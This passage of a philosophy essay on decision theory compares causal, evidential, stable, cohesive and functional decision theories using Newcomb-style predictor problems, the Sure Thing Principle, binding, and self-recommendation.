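| Orthodox CDT | No | A if a is below 5/9, B if it is above | A if a is below 5/9, B if it is above |
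| Skyrms and Joyce, at equilibrium | No | Either box | Either box |
| Arntzenius | Yes | Either box | Either box |
| EDT | Yes | A | A |
| Wedgwood, Barnett and Gallow | Yes | A | A |

Arntzenius permits an option if one of the best equilibria gives it a positive probability. Each game has only one equilibrium, in which you take A with probability 5/9, so he permits both boxes. Interpreting this probability as favouring A would satisfy the principle in Assistant but violate it in Half-Dollars, where the probability is the same but the principle requires a tie.

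EDT values A at 10 cents and B at nothing in both games. In Half-Dollars, A's value comes entirely from the chance that both boxes contain 50 cents, in which case your choice makes no difference. Causalists have always objected to valuing an act this way. Gallow's theory comes from *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News* (2020), which argues that EDT manages the wrong kind of news. EDT doesn't separate good news about what nature has provided from news about whether an act would make things worse.

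Yet Gallow's theory, which compares two options in the same way as Barnett's, also favours A, because taking A is the smaller mistake. If you take A, you think you are 80 cents worse off than with B. If you take B, you think you are $1 worse off than with A.

Wedgwood's theory favours A for a similar reason. This is surprising because Wedgwood wants to compare options only within each state, a rule Bassett (2015) calls Gandalf's principle in *A critique of benchmark theory*. If both boxes contain 50 cents, neither beats the other, so that state adds nothing to either score. But that state has a 20% probability if you take A, which leaves only 80% for the state in which A is the wrong box. So the state improves A's score even though the boxes are equally good in it.

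Abelard Podgorski's *Tournament decision theory* (2022) traces CDT's problems to "decision-dependence", which occurs when your decision can affect something you use to evaluate the options. Podgorski treats a choice as a tournament, comparing the options in pairs. Gallow's proofs cover every stable theory that meets his assumptions, so any such theory must break the Sure Thing Principle, however it combines the pairwise comparisons.

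### Future selves as voters

An earlier result helps explain why no rule for combining these numbers will work. Briggs (2010), in *Decision-theoretic paradoxes as voting paradoxes*, treats decision rules as voting rules, with the agent's possible future selves as the voters. Briggs argues that no decision rule does everything we want, just as no voting rule does. The alleged counterexamples to EDT, CDT and Wedgwood's theory have the structure of voting paradoxes. In most decisions the voters are unanimous, and all plausible theories agree.

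Gallow's tables fit this comparison well. The column headed "given that you take A" shows how your future self would value the boxes after taking A, and the other column shows how he would value them after taking B. In Assistant, each of these two voters prefers the box he didn't take.

In an online discussion of Briggs's paper, one reader wondered whether the problem would disappear if the voters reported how much they valued each option and not just their order of preference, since this helps with some voting paradoxes. Another replied that the result also covers theories that use such numbers. Gallow's proof gives every theory the exact numbers, so it avoids this possible weakness. But a stable theory that obeys the Weak Sure Thing Principle can't use the fact that one self regrets his choice more than another does, because the principle allows us to stretch or shift one voter's numbers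 and leave the other's alone.

Each stable theory in the table requires some comparison between the voters. EDT compares what A is worth to the self who takes A with what B is worth to the self who takes B. Barnett and Gallow compare the two selves' regrets. Orthodox CDT weights each voter by the probability of becoming him, and when we suppose that some state is false, those weights change to compensate for the rescaled numbers. A stable theory ignores these probabilities, so it can't compensate in this way.

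Comparing regrets also gives odd results. *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* considers a version of the Psychopath Button in which pressing is worth −90 if Paul is a psychopath and 100 if he isn't. Paul is almost certain that he is a psychopath if he presses and that he isn't if he refrains. Wedgwood's formula tells him to press, because if he refrains he almost certainly misses out on 100, whereas if he presses he almost certainly loses only 90. But if pressing seemed wrong because it would almost certainly kill him, a larger reward for people who aren't psychopaths doesn't seem to be a reason to change that verdict.

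### The price of giving up the principle

Briggs (2015) argues in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* that breaking the principle can also cost money, because people who break it may adopt a dominated strategy in a series of choices. The argument is about Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which Solomon used to defend a causalist who takes the envelope from the Frustrater.

Suppose you have Solomon's risk function, r(x) = x², and someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, you get $100. If it lands heads, you may take $100 or a gamble with a 90% chance of $130 and a 10% chance of nothing. Once the coin has landed heads, the gamble has a risk-weighted value of 0.9² × 130, or about $105, so you will take it. Before the toss, however, a plan to gamble on heads is worth only 0.95² × 100 + 0.45² × 30, or about $96. You would therefore pay $2 before the toss to have the gamble withdrawn,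 which guarantees you $98, even though keeping the $2 and refusing the gamble would have guaranteed you $100.

Buchak replies that Briggs's argument fails, but accepts that it reveals some drawbacks of the theory. Buchak thinks the main complaint is that people who follow the theory lose a valuable tool for simplifying their decisions. In the example, both plans pay $100 on tails, but someone who follows the theory can't ignore tails when comparing them.

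Stable theories can lead to the same kind of loss in predictor problems. Suppose taking box A in Half-Dollars now costs 5 cents. By Barnett's rule, you should still take A, because you would then think yourself 85 cents worse off than with B, whereas if you took B you would think yourself 95 cents worse off than with A. But if someone first tells you whether both boxes contain 50 cents, you will prefer B either way. If both do, B saves you 5 cents. Otherwise, taking A leaves you $1.05 worse off than B would, while taking B leaves you only 95 cents worse off than A would.

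Now suppose you can pay 2 cents not to be told, and the predictor forecasts the box you finally take. You foresee that you will take A if you pay and B if you listen. Paying would leave you with 87 cents of regret and listening with 93, so by the same rule you should pay. But you would have been 2 cents better off in every state if you had listened and taken A anyway. Wedgwood's and Gallow's theories give the same result, and so does EDT.

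The argument therefore applies here too, but it supports the principle less strongly than it does with the coin. Someone who maximises ordinary expected value never pays the $2. Obeying the principle doesn't give the same protection in predictor problems. Orthodox CDT obeys it, yet its followers pay 20 cents on Monday to avoid the Adversarial Offer and $60 to swap boxes in Utility Cycle.

The coin example also supports only part of what Gallow's causal version requires. Heads is equally likely whatever you choose, so Jeffrey's stricter version already rules out the preferences that cost you $2. In Half-Dollars, the probability that each box holds 50 cents is 20% if you take A and almost zero if you take B, so Jeffrey's version doesn't apply. EDT satisfies Jeffrey's version, and so do Wedgwood's, Barnett's and Gallow's theories when there are two options. Defenders of these theories can therefore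 agree with Briggs about the coin. Arntzenius can't make this reply so easily, because the assistant is equally likely to interfere whichever box you take, and his theory still doesn't favour A.

Giving up the causal version raises another problem for a causalist. Savage's businessman reasons like a two-boxer who says he would take both boxes if he knew the million was there, and would also take both if he knew it wasn't. An evidentialist can ask why this reasoning is compelling in Newcomb's problem if the principle behind it fails in Half-Dollars. The causalist can answer with a narrower principle, that if one of two options is better in every state, you should take it. Wedgwood's, Barnett's and Gallow's theories all satisfy this principle when there are only two options, and it is enough to justify two-boxing. It doesn't apply to Half-Dollars, because neither box is better in every state.

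## Committing before the prediction: theories that recommend replacing themselves

A causalist takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem because the predictor has already settled what is in them. Before she examines him, that reason doesn't apply, and CDT gives different advice. Suppose she will examine him tomorrow and has a 99% chance of predicting correctly. Today he can bind himself to take only the opaque box, so that he can't change his choice later. She will probably foresee this and put the million in, so binding himself is worth 0.99 · $1,000,000, or $990,000. If he doesn't bind himself, he knows he will take both boxes, which is worth 0.99 · $1,000 + 0.01 · $1,001,000, or $11,000. CDT therefore recommends that he pay anything up to $979,000 to bind himself.

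He has to make it impossible for himself to take both boxes, perhaps by giving a friend the only key to the transparent box. A private resolution isn't enough, because after the examination CDT will recommend breaking it for $1,000, and the predictor can foresee that. A computer program could bind itself by rewriting its source code before the predictor reads it. Followers of EDT don't need to bind themselves in this version, because they expect to take one box anyway.

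### Transparent boxes

Followers of EDT do need a commitment if they can see the money. In a version of Newcomb's problem that goes back to Gibbard and Harper, both boxes are transparent and one holds $1,000. In the setup used in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023), the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the other box if and only if she expects that you would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million.

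Once you see the million, your choice can't give you any more evidence that it is there. EDT therefore agrees with CDT that you should take both boxes. A predictor who is right 99% of the time will usually have foreseen this, so followers of both theories average $11,000. Someone who had bound herself to leave the $1,000 whenever she saw the million would average 0.99 · $1,000,000 + 0.01 · $1,000, or $990,010, since she could still take the $1,000 if the other box was empty. Suppose that a lawyer offers to bind you in this way for $500,000. Whether you accept depends on your theory and on when he asks:

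| The lawyer asks | Follower of CDT | Follower of EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Before the examination | Accepts | Accepts |
| After the examination, before you look | Refuses | Accepts |
| After you look | Refuses | Refuses |

After the examination, a causalist thinks that binding himself can't put the million in the box and might cost him $1,000 as well as the fee. Until she looks in the box, an evidentialist still sees binding herself as excellent evidence that the million is there.

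### Must a theory recommend itself?

Each theory therefore sometimes recommends paying a fortune to avoid following it later. Brian Skyrms raised the general issue in 1982, noting that choosing a theory for a whole series of decisions is itself a decision.

*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) gives a precise test of whether a theory recommends itself. A comprehensive strategy assigns an option to every decision problem an agent might face. Given certain beliefs and desires, a theory is self-recommending if the strategies its followers carry out are among the ones it rates best.

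Some failures of this test are harmless. If you know a coin landed heads but will have forgotten by the time you can bet on it, EDT may favour the strategy "always bet on heads" over the strategy of following EDT. If you care about other people's happiness now but expect to care only about money later, your theory will favour strategies that keep promoting happiness. An alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere at her local bar would do best to go there and not drink, but if she expects to give in, her theory recommends staying at home. Meacham sets such cases aside by considering only agents who update their beliefs in the standard way, keep the same desires and are almost certain to follow their theory.

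EDT still fails the test with transparent boxes. CDT fails it in Newcomb's problem before the examination, and also in Satan's Apple, which involves no predictor. In Meacham's version, Eve is offered an apple cut into infinitely many pieces. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces she is expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. She has a reason to accept each piece, so she accepts them all and ends up with −9. A strategy of taking the first hundred pieces and then stopping would have given her nearly the whole apple and kept her in Eden.

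Meacham considers these failures a reason, though not a conclusive one, to look for another theory. A causalist can reply that holding a theory may benefit you for reasons unrelated to the quality of its advice. If someone offered you a million dollars to believe that the earth is flat, it might be wise to acquire the belief, but the offer wouldn't be evidence for it. Similarly, the predictor pays people who are disposed to leave $1,000 behind, but that doesn't show that they should leave it.

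This is a fair reply about predictors, although an opponent will say that the two cases differ. A belief can be profitable and false, but decision theory is supposed to tell people how to get what they want, so it is less obvious what else could make its advice correct. The reply doesn't help Eve, because nobody rewards or punishes her for her theory and she loses Eden only through her own choices.

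### Blaming the inability to bind

Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne concluded in 2004 that Eve's theory isn't at fault in Satan's Apple. If she could bind herself to stop after some finite number of pieces, CDT and EDT would both allow it. On their view, rational people who can't bind themselves are exploited in some situations. Meacham states the underlying idea as the Binding Principle, under which a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves.

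Binding here means having an extra option that leads straight to the outcome of a whole strategy. Willpower wouldn't have the same effect. If a strong-willed follower of CDT plans to do what CDT will recommend, her plan doesn't change the outcome, and if she plans to do something else and succeeds, she is no longer following CDT.

The principle would excuse a lot, including what CDT does in a case Reed Richter imagined. The man from Damascus is halfway between the two cities, an hour's walk from each, five hours before nightfall, when jackals will eat anyone still in the desert. He is tired and thirsty. Each step towards Aleppo makes him more confident that Death is there, so he turns round, and the same thing happens on the way to Damascus. Under CDT he wanders for four hours and then hurries to whichever city is nearer. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city and walk there.

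The principle also helps EDT more than CDT in the argument about who gets rich. An evidentialist who can bind herself will do well when the boxes are transparent, and will bind herself to bet on the Yankees before anyone tells her whether she will win. A causalist who can bind himself will still be poor if the predictor made her forecast before he was born, because nothing he does can influence it. The principle also would not excuse every loss to a bookmaker. It would excuse the causalist who pays on Monday to avoid Tuesday's Adversarial Offer, but not the one who buys a box on Tuesday, because binding himself not to buy at that point is only another way of not buying.

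Meacham rejects the principle. Eve might be fine if she could bind herself, but that would be a different situation, and the complaint was about the advice she gets in this one. He compares this defense to defending CDT in Death in Damascus on the grounds that a man with a coin Death can't predict would be content to toss it. That man faces a different and much easier problem. Omniscience would also help, but nobody thinks that this lets us ignore a theory's bad advice to people who aren't omniscient.

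He does accept a weaker principle, that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if no theory could avoid it without the agent binding herself. Wells made the same distinction when he discussed the evidentialist who pays not to see a light. The weaker principle doesn't excuse Eve's theory, because she could stay in Eden without binding herself if she followed a different theory.

Meacham's argument seems right, but it leaves the causalist free to deny that the result in Newcomb's problem is a bad one. On his view, it is sensible to pay $979,000 before the examination, because doing so will probably bring him the million, and it would be sensible to take both boxes afterwards, because doing so brings him another $1,000.

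### Acting as you would have bound yourself

To show that a theory can avoid these results without binding, Meacham constructs one. It tells you to choose whatever you would have bound yourself to choose at the start, if you had been able to. Let S be a comprehensive strategy and w a complete way for things to turn out:

C(S) = Σ P₀(w : S) · D₀(w)

P₀ and D₀ are your initial probabilities and desires, before you learned anything relevant. P₀(w : S) can be the probability of w conditional on your following S, which gives an evidential version of the theory, or the probability w would have if you were to follow S, which gives a causal version. You choose a strategy with the highest value of C and follow it in the problem you face. Meacham calls this cohesive decision theory.

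Eve may now stop eating, whether or not she made a plan beforehand. With transparent boxes, the evidential version tells you to leave the $1,000 when you see the million. It takes what you see into account, because the strategy "leave the $1,000 if the million is there, and otherwise take it" depends on it, but what you see doesn't change how you rank the strategies.

People often object to Meacham that an agent should do what is reasonable given her present beliefs, not her initial ones. He answers that this begs the question if "reasonable" means whatever standard decision theory recommends. It is also unclear which initial beliefs count. The agent's first beliefs seem arbitrary, so Meacham prefers the beliefs she ought to have if she had no evidence.

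His answer is fair, but someone who sees $1,001,000 and leaves $1,000 of it behind knows that she gains nothing by doing so. Meacham lists this among the theory's counterintuitive results. He also points out that the theory implies that the alcoholic should go to the bar. The formula rates each strategy as if she were sure to follow it, so "go and don't drink" ranks highest even though she expects to drink. This seems the more serious problem, because it arises without a predictor and many people face decisions like hers.

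### A peppermint before the examination

Under Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, agents should also stick to the best plan, but only if they have made one. If Eve planned to stop after a hundred pieces, she must stop there, whereas Meacham's theory only permits it. The requirement doesn't apply to someone who first hears of the transparent boxes while looking at them, because they have no earlier plan to carry out.

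Under policy-CDT, you follow the policy that CDT would have rated best at the first decision in the problem, even if you made no plan at that point. In the Adversarial Offer with its Monday payment, the seller made her forecast on Sunday, before your first decision, so CDT would have rated it best to refuse to pay on Monday and then buy a box on Tuesday. You avoid the certain loss of 20 cents, but you still lose 25 cents on average.

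The difficulty is that the verdict now depends on when you make your first decision. Suppose the predictor examines you at nine and you choose between one box and two at noon. If that is your only decision, the boxes are already full or empty when you make it, and policy-CDT recommends taking both. Now suppose a friend also offers you a peppermint at eight, and whether you accept it affects neither the prediction nor the boxes. Your first decision now comes before the examination, so your policy covers both the peppermint and the boxes, and adopting it can influence the prediction. Policy-CDT therefore recommends taking one box at noon, since accepting the peppermint and then taking one box is worth about $990,000, while accepting it and then taking both is worth about $11,000.

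This is a new kind of incoherence, and CDT itself doesn't have it, since it recommends taking two boxes at noon in both stories. A defender could say that everyone makes some choice before nine, so the policy should date from the earliest choice of your life. That deals with the peppermint, but you would still take one box if the predictor made her forecast when you were ten and two boxes if she made it before you were born, even though the boxes and her accuracy were the same.

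MacDermott and colleagues avoid the dependence on dates by not treating the policy as something you adopt at a particular time. They draw causal graphs in which an agent's decision rule is a separate variable from her decision, and an accurate forecast always depends on the rule. A CDT agent considers changing her decision while holding fixed what she has observed, whereas an "updateless" agent considers changing her rule and doesn't take the observation into account. They point out that both departures from CDT are necessary, because an agent who compares rules after conditioning on seeing the million will still take both boxes.

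On this approach the peppermint makes no difference. But when you compare rules at noon, you are imagining that the predictor would have seen a different rule at nine. A causalist will say that you can't bring that about at noon.

### Functional decision theory

Even an updateless causal theory treats a copy of you as a separate agent. Suppose two programs with identical source code play a Prisoner's Dilemma. In Schwarz's version, from *On Functional Decision Theory*, the players are a woman and her clone. Each serves five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years.

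You could imagine changing a program's policy in two ways. Changing the result of compiling the code on one machine would leave the other copy as it was, so each program would do better to confess. Changing how the code compiles everywhere would change both copies, so each would do better to stay silent. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, takes the wider view. It tells an agent to choose as if she were settling the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone or anything runs it, including inside a predictor's head. MacDermott and colleagues compare the theories' verdicts:

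| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Identical programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Confess |
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Stay silent |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Confess |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Stay silent |
| FDT | One box | One box | Stay silent |

Schwarz, who refereed a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares, calls some of FDT's recommendations insane. Suppose you have a secret that would ruin you, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for $1. She is extremely good at predicting who will pay and rarely bothers anyone else. According to FDT, you should refuse to pay, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so you can no longer avoid it.

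The example requires a remarkably accurate blackmailer. Suppose she predicts correctly with probability p, and that ruin would cost you R dollars. People who would pay lose p dollars on average, and people who would refuse lose (1 − p) · R. At 99% accuracy, refusing is the better policy only if ruin costs less than $99. If ruin costs $1,000,000, refusing is better only if the blackmailer makes no more than about one mistake in a million. A follower of FDT will therefore hardly ever ruin herself to save $1, although Schwarz is right that refusing is terrible for her once the demand arrives.

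A reader of Schwarz's post similarly argued that situations where FDT does worse than CDT are either impossible or less likely than situations where FDT does better. Schwarz accepts that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population. He thinks a somewhat better test is which theory gets better results in a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how people came to face them, but he admits he can't prove this.

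Schwarz's Procreation case is harder to answer with averages. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he values existing, even miserably. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. He gains nothing by having them, since he already exists. Schwarz notes that this reasoning counts what FDT would have recommended to his father as well as the effects of the man's own dispositions.

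Schwarz's other main objection is that FDT's calculation involves supposing that a mathematical function has an output it doesn't have. If FDT in fact recommends taking one box, the calculation still requires working out what would happen if it recommended taking two. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false statement of that kind, including both that the box is full and that it is empty. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they haven't explained how to make such suppositions.

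Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, thinks every theory has this problem. Topper argues that a good decision procedure is deterministic, so it always gives the same output for the same input. A program that is going to choose one option must still consider what would happen if it chose another, even though that choice is mathematically impossible. Schwarz disagrees. He says that when we ask what would happen if you took one box, we imagine a possible situation in which your decision procedure has that output. He suggests that FDT could likewise ask an agent to suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a given option.

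That would make the supposition possible, but it might no longer cover the other copy of the program. MacDermott and colleagues, who are more sympathetic to FDT, also say that nobody can yet explain how an agent could discover what depends on her decision procedure in the required sense, even in principle. They think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute, since it needs only ordinary conditional probabilities.

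Schwarz would rather change what agents care about than change their decision theory. A follower of CDT who is proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will refuse to pay a blackmailer, and one who cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own will stay silent in a prisoner's dilemma with her clone. Both would still take two boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that problem practically never arises.

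### Coherent intentions

Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, argue for one-boxing without relying on an impossible supposition. They hold that a rational person's beliefs, desires and intentions fit together over time, so a decision is a process that has already begun when the predictor examines you and ends when you take the boxes. Your psychology causes both her forecast and your choice, so they think it is wrong to treat the choice as independent of the opaque box's contents.

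They compare this to a golf swing. A golfer has to follow through to hit the ball well, although the ball has already left the club by then. Suppose a golfer with a sore shoulder reasons that following through can't affect a ball in flight, and decides to stop her swing once she has hit the ball. She will keep hitting bad shots, because a golfer who plans to stop doesn't swing properly before she hits the ball.

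Causalists accept that you should be disposed to take one box when the predictor examines you, and the analogy explains why. It is less convincing about the choice itself. If the golfer swung fully intending to follow through and then found that she could stop without pain, stopping wouldn't harm the shot. Viger and colleagues would say that a good predictor detects anyone who is going to change her mind like this. The predictor usually will, but this only gives the player evidence about what is already in the box, and the two sides disagree about whether such evidence is a reason to leave $1,000 behind.

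Their appeal to coherence also doesn't favour taking one box over taking both. They argue that if a committed one-boxer took both boxes at the last moment, her decision would clash with her psychological history and so be irrational. By the same standard, a woman who has intended all her life to take both boxes would be irrational to take one. To criticise her for taking both, they need to add that a rational player does whatever will reliably get her the most money. They do add this, but it is the old argument that one-boxers end up richer, which doesn't depend on coherence.

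They treat the transparent version as incoherent because of players they call defiers, who take both boxes if they see the million and only the empty box if they don't. If the predictor forecasts whether a player will take one box or two and fills the boxes accordingly, she is always wrong about a defier, so she can't be right 99% of the time. In MacDermott and colleagues' version, she forecasts only what a player would do on seeing the million, which removes the problem. She expects a defier to take both boxes, so the defier usually sees no million, takes only the empty box and gets nothing.

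### Judging theories by what their followers earn

Greene thinks that people who take only one box when both are transparent are asking a good question, but that decision theorists have misdescribed it. He calls Meacham's and McClennen's theories "success-first" and proposes to test them as a pharmacist tests drugs, by varying one thing and observing the result. He borrows an example from Thomas Schelling, in which two people in separate rooms each say "heads" or "tails" and win a prize if they match. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either answer, so players who follow it match half the time. In practice, most people say "heads" and so match much more often. Schelling concluded that a rule that works this well is rational, whatever its justification.

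In Newcomb's problem, which choice does better depends on what an experimenter varies. If she varies the act and holds the prediction fixed, people who take both boxes always get $1,000 more, whether or not the boxes are transparent. If she varies the theory people follow and lets the predictor respond to it, people whose theory tells them to take one box do far better in both versions. Greene concludes that the disagreement is mainly about what to vary, not how to define expected value, so someone can recommend taking one box and still care only about causes and effects.

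This is a helpful way to describe the dispute but doesn't settle it. A person in front of two boxes is choosing an act, so a causalist will say that the experiment on acts should guide her.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, carries out the comparison of theories mathematically. He imagines a policy-maker who can spread a theory through a whole population, for example by education, and asks which theory would leave people best off on average. He proves that if people's beliefs are accurate and a theory affects them only through the acts it recommends, CDT does at least as well as EDT. In Newcomb's problem a theory may also affect people through the forecast. Let x be the sum in the transparent box, z the larger sum, and Δ the amount by which giving people CDT instead of EDT would raise the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. CDT does better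 if and only if

Δ < x/z

With the usual sums, x/z is 0.001. A predictor who relied on people's age and schooling could be right 99% of the time, but Δ would still be zero if a change of theory altered neither. Spreading EDT would then cost everyone $1,000. If she instead read brain activity that depends on a person's theory, Δ might be close to 1, and EDT's followers would be nearly a million dollars richer.

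A theory that sometimes recommends randomising may beat both. Suppose if someone takes both boxes with probability p, the predictor expects this with probability p². Taking both boxes one time in 2,000 then earns 25 cents more on average than never doing so.

Sjölander's result doesn't establish whether an agent should choose acts or policies. His model has only one decision, and he leaves sequences of decisions for later work. He also measures what happens when someone else imposes a theory, so a causalist could agree with every calculation and still take both boxes.

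Any ranking of theories by earnings also depends on which predictors exist, since a predictor can reward any theory by name, as Oesterheld and Conitzer observe. A predictor could, for example, give $1,000,000 to everyone whose theory is "take the first option in alphabetical order". Followers of CDT, EDT and FDT would all get nothing, even if they chose that option, because the predictor pays people for their theory, whatever they choose.

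Yudkowsky and Soares therefore compare theories only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, or would behave, in that problem. Schwarz doubts that this is a neutral test. If "depends" means that behaviour is evidence about the outcome, EDT will often do best. If it means that behaviour causes the outcome, causalists will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, since the outcome also depends on what is already in the opaque box.

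The same kind of predictor is a problem for the advice to adopt whichever theory recommends itself. If you know that she will examine you tomorrow, CDT and EDT both tell you to switch to the alphabetical theory tonight. So no theory that responds to such incentives will recommend itself in every situation. Yet a foolish theory can easily recommend itself. Someone who follows the alphabetical theory, choosing from a list of theories, will pick "alphabetical" over "causal", "evidential" and "functional".

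Even a sensible search for a decision theory that recommends itself may give different answers depending on when it starts. Suppose that one predictor examined you yesterday and another will examine you tomorrow, and each will then offer you the usual two boxes. If you use CDT to choose a theory today, it favours a rule that takes both boxes from yesterday's predictor and one box from tomorrow's. Once you adopt this rule, it recommends itself, because it always follows the policy that looked best today. If you had used CDT to choose two days ago, before either examination, it would have favoured a rule that takes one box from each predictor, and that rule would also recommend itself.
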